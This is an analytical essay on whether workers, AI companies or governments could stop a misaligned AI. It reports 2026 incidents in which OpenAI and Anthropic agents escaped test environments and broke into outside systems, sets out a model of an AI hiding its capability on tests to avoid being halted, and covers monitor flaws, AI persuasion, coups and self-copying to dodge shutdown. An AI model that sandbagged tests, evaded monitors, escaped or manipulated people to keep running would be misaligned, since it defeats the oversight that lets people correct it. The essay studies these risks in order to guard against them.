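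On June 18, US time, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, about eight weeks later, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Services Australia by email on September 10, after another four weeks.

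The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the problem on September 15 and rated its impact as low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until September 19. By then, the agency's head of information security had written that he would ask OpenAI not to make anything public without mutual agreement. So a government that knows about an incident may also have reasons to delay telling anyone else.

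Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24. He criticized OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have responded better. In the September 10 email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but it later said the model had, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

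In another case, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose models carried it out. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, linked it to Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

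For those few days, each company had only part of the knowledge a worker would need. Hugging Face knew that an AI had done something wrong but didn't know which one, while OpenAI knew which models it was running but didn't know that they had attacked anyone.

Some people at OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that around late May one of its teams saw an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On June 27, responders traced an alert to a test of the models' hacking abilities, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over an internal software service, and they shut the service down. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand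 how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed on July 7.

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, the transcript already showed the model writing in its reasoning that the target was real. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

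| Incident | When it happened | When the operator knew | When the operator told those affected | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (whose models) |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |

Both companies acted quickly once they learned of the incidents. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of a problem. OpenAI (2026) deactivated the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An optimist could add that every incident in the table came to light, and that Anthropic found all three of its own within a day of starting to look.

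That is fair, but the table can't include incidents nobody has found, so we can't tell from it how many get missed. The discoveries were also connected. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the other incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

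A misaligned AI might also be harder to catch than these models were. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI thought its models were fixated on solving a test. An AI with long-term plans would have more reason to avoid writing anything revealing in its transcripts. But both companies have since promised closer monitoring, which could shorten the delay.

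An electrician would have been among the last to hear. Albanese's announcement came 98 days after the Medicare breach. If the electrician and her colleagues had gone on strike the day of the announcement, and the strike had taken a month to affect the AI, it would have run unaffected for more than four months after the breach.

### When an AI gains by looking weak

Operators could try to find dangerous AIs by testing them before anyone relies on them. Mohseni has a result about when an AI would benefit from doing badly on such a test. The result concerns hidden capability rather than hidden goals, but capability affects how much damage a misaligned AI could do, so people might halt any AI that looks too capable.

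In the model, people test an AI once and then either halt it or let it continue. An AI of low capability can only look weak. A highly capable AI can show what it can do or pay some cost to hide it. Two other quantities matter:

- V is the value that the AI places on continuing. If people halt it, it gets 0.
- η (eta) is the chance that the test detects the concealment, in which case people see that the AI is highly capable.

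If people halt every AI they know to be highly capable, an honest one gets a payoff of 0. One that hides its capability has a 1 − η chance of continuing, for an expected payoff of (1 − η)V minus whatever it loses by hiding. It therefore gains by hiding whenever that loss is less than (1 − η)V.

Suppose that continuing is worth 100 to the AI, that it loses 20 by hiding whether or not it is caught, and that the test detects hiding 30% of the time. Hiding is then worth 70 − 20 = 50, so the AI hides. If the test detected hiding 90% of the time, hiding would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, and the AI would do better to be honest. With these values, the test has to detect more than 80% of attempts to make honesty the better choice.

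An AI that cares about people would hide its capability too. In the model, it values continuing to run as much as a misaligned AI does, and it may also value the good it could do for people. So if people catch an AI doing this, they learn that it is capable but nothing new about its goals.

The result assumes that capability and alignment are independent, so a highly capable AI is as likely to be misaligned as any other. It also requires highly capable AIs to be fairly rare, because otherwise people would stop trusting AIs that looked weak. In an invented example, half of all AIs are misaligned. People gain 10 by letting a weak AI continue and 20 by letting an aligned, highly capable one continue, but they lose 100 by letting a misaligned, highly capable one continue. On average, they lose 40 by letting a highly capable AI continue, so they would halt any they recognized.

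Now suppose 20 out of 100 AIs are highly capable and all of them hide it. The test catches 6, and the other 14 look just like the 80 weak ones. People gain 800 from the weak AIs and lose 560 from the hidden ones, so they are still better off letting all 94 continue, even though about one in seven is highly capable and half of those are misaligned. With these numbers, this holds until about 26% of AIs are highly capable. Beyond that, people would lose on average by letting weak-looking AIs continue, and the model has no equilibrium in which both sides make a definite choice rather than choosing at random.

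People could improve their chances of catching concealment by testing more than once. If they ran five independent tests, each with a 30% chance of detecting it, the AI would pass all five only about 17% of the time. The AI could then expect to lose slightly more than it gained by hiding. But an AI that can fool one test may well be able to fool similar ones, so five tests might not be much better than one.

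People could also make honesty more rewarding for the AI. Mohseni advises against deciding whether to halt an AI on its capability alone, since this gives every capable AI a reason to hide its capability. In the first example, if people let an openly capable AI continue under restrictions, and the AI valued this at 60, it would do better by being honest than by hiding. The restrictions would have to be strict enough to make a misaligned AI safe, but not so strict that hiding became the better choice.

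Nobody knows how well the model describes real AI systems. Mohseni cites an experiment in which researchers got language models to deliberately do badly on capability tests. This is evidence that they can, but not that they would choose to. An AI that didn't value continuing would have no selfish reason to hide. The model may also overestimate how readily people would halt an AI, since OpenAI's staff let a test go on in June even after they had traced an alert to it. If people are that slow to act, an AI has less need to hide, but people are also less protected.

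### Factories are easier to see than goals

An optimist can answer that people would see an AI preparing to do without human labor, even if they never discovered its goals. AI Impacts makes this point when it argues that chipmaking is easier to detect than deception. The electrician wouldn't have to notice the factory herself, as long as an inspector or a journalist noticed it and warned her.

But people could see the factory without knowing why it was there, since companies also have commercial reasons to automate. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that if some suppliers were slow to automate, AI companies could try to take over their part of the work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough.

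How strongly a chip factory that robots can run suggests a misaligned AI depends on how often companies would build one anyway. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have a misaligned AI, and 95 of those 100 build such a factory, as do 810 of the other 900. Seeing a company build one then raises the chance that its AI is misaligned from 10% to only about 10.5%. If just 45 of the other 900 built one, the chance would rise to about 68%. Cotra expects nearly everyone in the industry to want automated factories, which would weaken the argument from visibility.

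Observers could look instead for preparations that make no commercial sense, such as a large stock of chips that nobody plans to use or sell. A private power supply would be weaker evidence, since data centers already have their own generators.

Mohseni suggests a better approach, which is to monitor how much of the labor, chips and power that AI systems need still depends on people. This could warn people that they were about to lose their leverage, whatever the AI's goals were. They could then reserve some of the work for people as a precaution. But they might have to turn down a profitable factory without any evidence against the AI that would use it. They could also act too late, since it may not be clear how replaceable the remaining workers are.

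Even good monitoring of this kind could miss an AI that ruled through people, because it would have no urgent need for robot-run factories. Miners, chip workers and line crews would still be at their jobs, so humans would seem from the figures to have plenty of leverage. Any signs of trouble would be in decisions, such as whom a company promotes or which laws it lobbies for, and people can usually find an ordinary explanation for those.

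An AI that rules through people risks exposure, because the more of them it deals with, the more likely one is to notice something odd. But most of the workers it needs may never deal with it. The AI would have to persuade or deceive some managers and officials, whose ordinary orders would bring in everyone else. The electrician who replaces the circuit breaker, for example, helps the AI without anyone having to persuade or threaten her.

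## Would people who know still keep it running?

Suppose the electrician and her colleagues learn that their substation powers a misaligned AI. They might still not care enough about stopping it to refuse the work.

Pay is probably the most common reason people would keep working. People often work for employers they dislike or distrust, and the company the AI works through only has to keep paying the usual wage. The electrician might agree that the AI is dangerous but keep working to pay the rent.

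### The argument over slowing AI in 2026

The staff of AI companies are the nearest real example of people who know the risks and keep working. Many of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The statement had 1,134 signatures at its launch on July 28, 2026, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,171 a day later. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

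The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They didn't call for a halt. Leo Gao, who signed as a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that going slower would help but that nobody was willing to stop alone.

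Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back a model gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers. By her account, safety testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its model Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An electrician might keep a misaligned AI running for a similar reason, if she thought shutting it down would only hand power to a rival country's AI.

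In a second essay on pacing, published in November, Amodei gave a more hopeful reason to keep building. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company can push its competitors to be careful too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei may be right about AI that companies still control. But people who kept a misaligned AI running could reassure themselves in much the same way, by thinking it was better to have responsible people close to it.

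Others have heard the warnings and don't believe them. In May 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it was legitimate to worry about AI growing beyond human control, but that people were hyping the concern far beyond the evidence (quoted in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, a partisan blog post published by Freedom Bunker in 2026). Sacks suspected Anthropic of having an agenda. If an AI company announced that its model was misaligned, some electricians would probably suspect a business motive too.

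The disagreement continued through the autumn. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12. Two weeks later, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". By late October, Washington was losing patience with the AI leaders, according to Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026).

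*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the training or release of a model. Sacks called his plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies could afford the rules and startups could not. The full column, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws.

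This dispute was about the pace of future development, and nobody in it claimed to have caught an AI trying to take over. Clear proof of an attempt would change many minds, but the evidence might be only a few suspicious lines in a transcript, which Amodei and Sacks could easily interpret differently.

### What a short conversation can change

An AI could also try to talk people out of their objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current systems are. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, included 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

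In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a British policy issue. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders included ordinary people, world championship debaters and professional canvassers, and they could win cash prizes.

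In the first two experiments, AI moved people about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. It moved them 6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had practiced against the AI that beat them, the AI's lead was still about 4 points.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It answered within a second, with almost 300 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did about as well as the coached debaters. Without these limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under them.

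Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had lied. An AI might therefore not need good evidence to convince the electrician it was harmless.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. AI increased donations more than three times as much as the canvassers did. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again to see which effects had lasted. The attitude figures below cover only the people who replied.

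| Effect compared with a neutral conversation | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, right after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Attitudes, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | Too small to detect |
| Donation from the £1 bonus, right after the conversation | 21.3 pence | 6.6 pence |
| Donation from a new £1 bonus, about 4.5 months later | Too small to detect | Too small to detect |

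Persuading people to give a few pence to a children's charity is much easier than persuading them to help with a takeover. The donation cost participants almost nothing and went to a cause that few people oppose. Participants had also volunteered for online studies. They talked to strangers, whereas a friend at work might have more influence over the electrician than any chatbot.

Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But the electrician would have a much stronger warning than a label, because she would know this AI might be trying to fool her.

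The effect faded, but it might still last long enough to matter. Suppose the electrician rates her support for cutting off the AI at 60 out of 100. If the AI moved her as far as it moved people in the follow-up group, she would be at about 47 that evening and back at 58 within a year. The drop could be decisive if her crew had to choose the next morning whether to keep working. An AI that gave her instructions every day could also keep trying to persuade her, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. Its opponents could use their own AI to argue their side, if the supplier allowed it.

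### Allies who expect to gain

Some people might want an AI to have more power. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a November 2026 Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Even people who want to hand over some decisions would presumably want a benevolent AI to make them, but they might take longer than others to conclude that an AI making them had to be stopped.

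An ambitious person might help an AI without sharing its aims. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company could use advanced AI to seize power. Loyal machines could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation dictators now need.

In most of Forethought's scenarios, the AI does what the coup plotters want. But the plotters might also use a misaligned AI that had deceived them, and their coup could succeed until the AI took power for itself. Forethought thinks people are less likely to attempt a coup with an AI that is obviously misaligned.

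A plotter might take the risk even if he suspected the AI. Suppose a general values his present position at 1, ruling the country at 10, and a takeover by the AI at 0. If the coup is sure to succeed, he gains on average as long as he thinks the AI has more than a 10% chance of staying loyal. He would go ahead even if he thought it had an 85% chance of betraying him, since his expected value would be 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 he has now. The gamble would be terrible for almost everyone else in the country, because they would get a dictator at best.

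A general can send soldiers to the crews who repair transformers, even if he can't repair one himself. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. To make coups harder, it recommends testing AI systems for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and never letting one person command enough of it to stage one.

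The general might not keep his reward. Forethought expects that a ruler with enough AI could replace even his closest supporters, and an AI could do the same to the general once it no longer needed him. He might recognize this and refuse to help, but many people have helped rulers who later turned on them.

### Stalin's example

In the debate about whether an AI could survive on one chip and two robots, Byrnes also asked why an AI couldn't do what Stalin did. Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union with ordinary human intelligence and charisma. People say they would shut down an AI if they caught it trying to gain power by bad means. Byrnes argued that people could have said the same about jailing Stalin, but it didn't happen. Stalin needed farmers, soldiers and railway workers, as any ruler does, and many of them knew whom they were serving.

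Noosphere89 answered that Stalin's rise took a long time. Stalin already had considerable power as General Secretary of the Communist Party. He worked with loyalists, broke alliances when it suited him, and only later used violence to show that nobody was safe. He also didn't have to build a civilization from almost nothing. The Communists had popular support and an existing industrial base, and others, such as Trotsky, handled the logistics.

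This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by an AI that has to replace human industry first, but a much weaker one against an AI that rules through people, because the power plants and chip factories are already staffed and running. Noosphere89 accepted this, and expected a successful AI takeover to look rather like Stalin's rise. The AI would start without an official position like Stalin's, but companies and governments might give it more and more authority, or an official might act on its behalf.

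Stalin's rule also shows how fear can keep people working. An AI with access to cameras, phones and payroll records could find out who was refusing and cut off their pay, or ask the police to arrest them. It might not have to threaten many people. Noosphere89 thinks most successful coups are won less by fighting than by getting everyone to expect that everyone else will follow one group.

Forethought makes a similar point with the example of an army that relies on one AI system for advice. A few officers hack the system so that it tells everyone at once that the officers' coup has broad support and has already succeeded, and soldiers who would have resisted give up. Electricians who received the same kind of message might keep working for an AI they hated, because each thought the others had already given in.

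### Could an AI win over everyone it needs?

Stalin had to control one country, but an AI that needs today's chip industry depends on people in many. AI Impacts thought that being spread across countries, and perhaps having different ideologies, would make these people harder to bring into cooperation. According to dnhkng, Ukraine supplied about half of the neon for chipmaking before 2022, and China does 85 to 90% of rare-earth processing. Even an AI with powerful allies in the US government would therefore still need China to cooperate.

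Suppose the AI needs ten groups of workers, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to keep it running. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is only about 11%. That would be a serious obstacle, but the decisions would probably be linked. The AI could reassure every group with the same story, and each group would find it easier to keep working if the others did. If one country cut the AI off, a rival might offer it electricity and protection in return for its help.

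The AI also wouldn't have to win over all ten at once. If rare-earth refiners refused to work, the AI might not be hurt for years, so it could concentrate at first on the people who supply its power. AI Impacts' argument is strongest for an AI that wants to keep growing, because such an AI would need the whole supply chain to keep working.

In his debate with Cotra, Lee said that a society of people taking an AI's orders through earpieces might be possible a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people can. But he expected people to refuse to live that way.

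He may be right if they see the work as being ruled by a machine. But software already directs some warehouse workers from shelf to shelf through headsets, and they may think of it as just a job. An AI could start in much the same way, with human managers and decent pay. By the time workers realized how much it controlled, they might depend on it for their income.

Skilled workers could also keep working but do it badly. In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng argues that an AI that took control by force would lose their tacit knowledge. An engineer might know that one machine runs slightly hot and adjust another setting to compensate. If she stopped adjusting it, the AI would see more chips fail but might not know why. Even complete surveillance would not reveal what makes an expert feel that something is wrong with a batch.

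This form of resistance is promising because it is hard to tell from an honest mistake. But it would more often reduce output than stop it. If the share of working chips fell from 90% to 50%, roughly the gap that dnhkng reports between TSMC and Samsung, production would drop by about 44%. An AI that only wanted to replace worn-out chips might manage with the remaining output. Line crews and tanker drivers would find it harder to hide a refusal, because it is obvious whether the power has come back on.

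Coerced experts can also do excellent work. Stalin's secret police ran prison design bureaus for arrested engineers, and Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber in one of them. The authorities didn't have to understand everything he knew, because they could see whether the plane flew. They could also offer him his freedom, and they released him in 1941.

All of this would be easier for an AI that needed fewer people. With $1 billion a year for extra pay, bribes or guards, it could spend $100 on each of 10 million workers, or $1 million on each of 1,000. Cotra worried about willing defectors as well as coerced workers. If one in a thousand of those 10 million workers were willing to help, the AI would have 10,000 volunteers. They could not run today's supply chain, but an AI that needed only 1,000 people would have ten times as many as it required.

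Relying on volunteers would also avoid the optimists' objections. The AI could gather them in one friendly country, they would have chosen to wear the earpieces, and the experts among them would have no reason to hide what they knew. But the volunteers would need the right skills, and there would be so few of them that the AI could be in trouble if even one electrician changed her mind about helping.

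Lee doubted that an AI would ever need so few people. If it needed only a thousand human bodies, he said, it could use robots instead, even if they broke down once a week and constantly had to be repaired or replaced. The number of people it needed might therefore fall quickly from millions to none. In that case, the AI would have little use for a small group of coerced workers or volunteers, but once it needed no one, it would also have nothing to fear from people who refused to work.

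## Could enough people refuse together, and what would it cost them?

The number of people who must refuse to work for a misaligned AI in order to stop it depends on how many can do the same job. If only one firm makes a part that the AI can't run without, that firm can stop it alone. But if fifty crews can replace a transformer, all fifty must refuse, because any one of them could do the work.

### How many refusals would stop the AI

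Suppose an AI needs m inputs, such as electricity, cooling and spare parts, and would stop if it lost any one of them. Each input has n suppliers who can stand in for one another. To cut off an input, all n suppliers have to keep refusing until the AI's stock of it runs out. But people only have to cut off one of the m inputs to stop the AI.

As an invented illustration, let each supplier refuse with probability p, whatever the others do. All n suppliers of a given input then refuse with probability pⁿ, so the AI keeps that input with probability 1 − pⁿ. It keeps all m inputs with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ. The chance that it loses at least one, and stops, is therefore:

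1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ

Suppose the AI needs 20 inputs (m = 20) and each supplier has a 10% chance of refusing (p = 0.1). If each input has a single supplier, the chance of a stop is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even though each supplier will probably keep working. If each input has three suppliers, the chance that all three refuse is one in a thousand, and the chance of a stop falls to about 2%. For an even chance of stopping the AI, each supplier's probability of refusing would need to be about 3% with one supplier per input, 32% with three, and 71% with ten.

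Chokepoints mattered so much in Mohseni's bargaining model for the same reason. But the formula treats every input alike, and the inputs that the AI needs soonest tend to have the most suppliers. ASML has no rival, but a running AI could do without it for years. The AI would need diesel sooner, but many drivers can deliver it. The ideal target would be something that the AI needs immediately and gets from one source. A data center's grid connection comes fairly close, since one utility usually owns the lines to the data center.

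### When everyone hears the same news

Real suppliers don't decide independently, because they read the same news and watch one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that strong public evidence against the AI comes out, and each supplier refuses with probability 82% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. Each supplier's overall chance of refusing is still 10%, but the chance of stopping an AI with 20 inputs changes a lot.

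| Suppliers for each input | Chance of a stop if refusals are independent | Chance of a stop if they depend on the same news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 40% |
| 2 | 18% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 10% |

Shared news helps when three suppliers have to refuse at once, because it gives them all the same reason at the same time. But it makes a stop less likely when one refusal would be enough, because far more suppliers than necessary refuse if the evidence comes out, and often none refuse if it doesn't. An AI with many interchangeable suppliers can therefore ignore a few doubters, but it has a strong motive to prevent a public scandal.

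Even strong evidence may fail to bring about a collective refusal if it reaches people privately. If every electrician in a region got a separate, confidential warning about the AI, and each would refuse to work if most of the others did, they might all keep working because none would know that the others had been warned. They would lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A union meeting can create it because the people in the room can see one another listening.

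People also differ in how many others they need to see act first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on one person. He imagined 100 people who might riot, but the example applies equally to people who might refuse to repair an AI's power supply. One person has a threshold of 0 and will refuse even if nobody else does. A second has a threshold of 1 and will refuse once one other person has, a third has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person's refusal brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 refuse.

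If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still refuse, but nobody would join her. The two groups hold almost identical views, but an outsider who saw only the results would probably conclude that the first group hated the AI and the second didn't mind it.

An AI might therefore break a strike by persuading one person not to join, if it could work out which one. Organizers could guard against this by finding several people who are willing to start. If five people would refuse without waiting for anyone, everyone with a threshold of 5 or less would join them, and one change of mind near the start would do no harm. A strike fund could also help by lowering the thresholds of people who can't afford to lose their pay.

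But thresholds work only if people can see how many others have refused. A crew at one substation can see how many of its own members have stopped work, but it would be much harder for them to check whether miners in Chile had, particularly if the AI could influence the news.

AI companies also have thresholds. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' critical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker*. The newsletter argues that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic's threshold was all of its rivals. By November it was acting at a threshold of 0, delaying a model without waiting for its rivals.

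### One operator can stop alone

Mass agreement is unnecessary if the operator is willing to act. A company that runs an AI in its own data centers can end a training run or turn off the machines without persuading any line workers. This is the best reply to doubts about collective refusal, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic gave some evidence for it.

OpenAI acted first, after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. As it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this training, a model practices tasks and gets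 rewards for doing well.

OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), its report on preparing Astra for release. At the start of September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other smaller-scale training and testing continued while the largest runs were on hold.

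On August 31, 2026, Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped outside organizations from running cybersecurity tests on unreleased models, and had briefly stopped its own tests. Both had since resumed with new safeguards. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Most of this training was running again, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for human review.

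In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The longest of these delays began without an incident. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief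 would need to copy it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

These companies stopped valuable work without a law, a strike or an agreement among their suppliers. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring systems use about 20% as much computing power as running the models they monitor.

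OpenAI also made pausing the default when staff are unsure. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before this change, OpenAI's staff had let a suspicious test continue. The new default makes a pause more likely when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually would be early in a takeover attempt.

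But the companies mostly paused training, testing and new releases. Neither reported switching off a model that customers were already using. Doing that would have cost the company revenue at once and disrupted everyone who relied on the model. So the pauses show that an operator will sometimes delay its next AI, but they are much weaker evidence that it would shut down a profitable one.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a pause. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. It still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already reported, in its stock market prospectus, a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. It objects more strongly that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume pretraining.

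### Would an operator choose to act?

An operator that promises to stop may later change its mind. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the people deciding this would have a great deal to lose by reaching that conclusion.

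Even a short delay can erase much of a company's lead over its competitors. Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning this delay was announced, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay.

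Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, doubts that companies or even one country can slow down for long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. In effect, he hopes China has a low threshold for joining. If China kept racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

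An operator that discovered an actual takeover attempt would have a much stronger reason to act than Anthropic had in November, because its own staff would also be in danger. If it still hesitated, the government could order it to switch off its machines. That would require one official decision and a cooperative or frightened company, but not a national strike.

### When the AI runs somewhere else

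A company can switch off only the machines it controls. A Vox article on stopping rogue AI points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers, and that a model could try to avoid shutdown by copying itself to any server it could reach.

*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical misaligned AI that, like its developers, hasn't solved the alignment problem. A more capable successor it designed might not share its goals, so it may think it safer to escape early than to wait for its developers to replace it.

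The evidence is mixed on whether today's models could do this. After the September incident, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route out that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

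An escaped large model would still need powerful chips to run on. Most of these are in data centers, whose owners could also turn them off, but every owner running a copy would have to act. Suppose copies of the AI are running at ten companies, any one of which could keep it going, and each company has a 90% chance of finding its copy and shutting it down. If the companies act independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

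Governments might also struggle to agree on what had happened. In one exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior American officials who had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A foreign government might otherwise see an American demand to shut down its data centers as an excuse to weaken a rival.

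### Cutting the power

Governments might be able to stop an AI on machines that its original operator doesn't control by cutting off the electricity. An AI can copy itself to another country in hours, but it can't move a 500-megawatt data center. Such a data center needs land, transformers and a grid connection, and someone usually has to approve the connection before the center opens. Once it is running, a few people in a utility's control room may be able to disconnect the data center.

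A government could also use the approval process to find out what a data center is for. Utilities already ask large customers how much power they need, and some also ask what it is for. Hydro-Québec has a separate category for customers who use at least 50 kilowatts for cryptocurrency computing, and it can charge customers differently if they declare another purpose and then use their connection for cryptocurrency. A similar rule could require data centers to disclose whether they train or run advanced AI, who rents their machines, and which of their services can safely go without power.

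Under such a rule, utility workers would know which data centers might be running a misaligned AI and which ones also served a hospital or a bank. They could then cut power to the AI without cutting off everybody else, provided the operator had told the truth and put the essential services on separate circuits.

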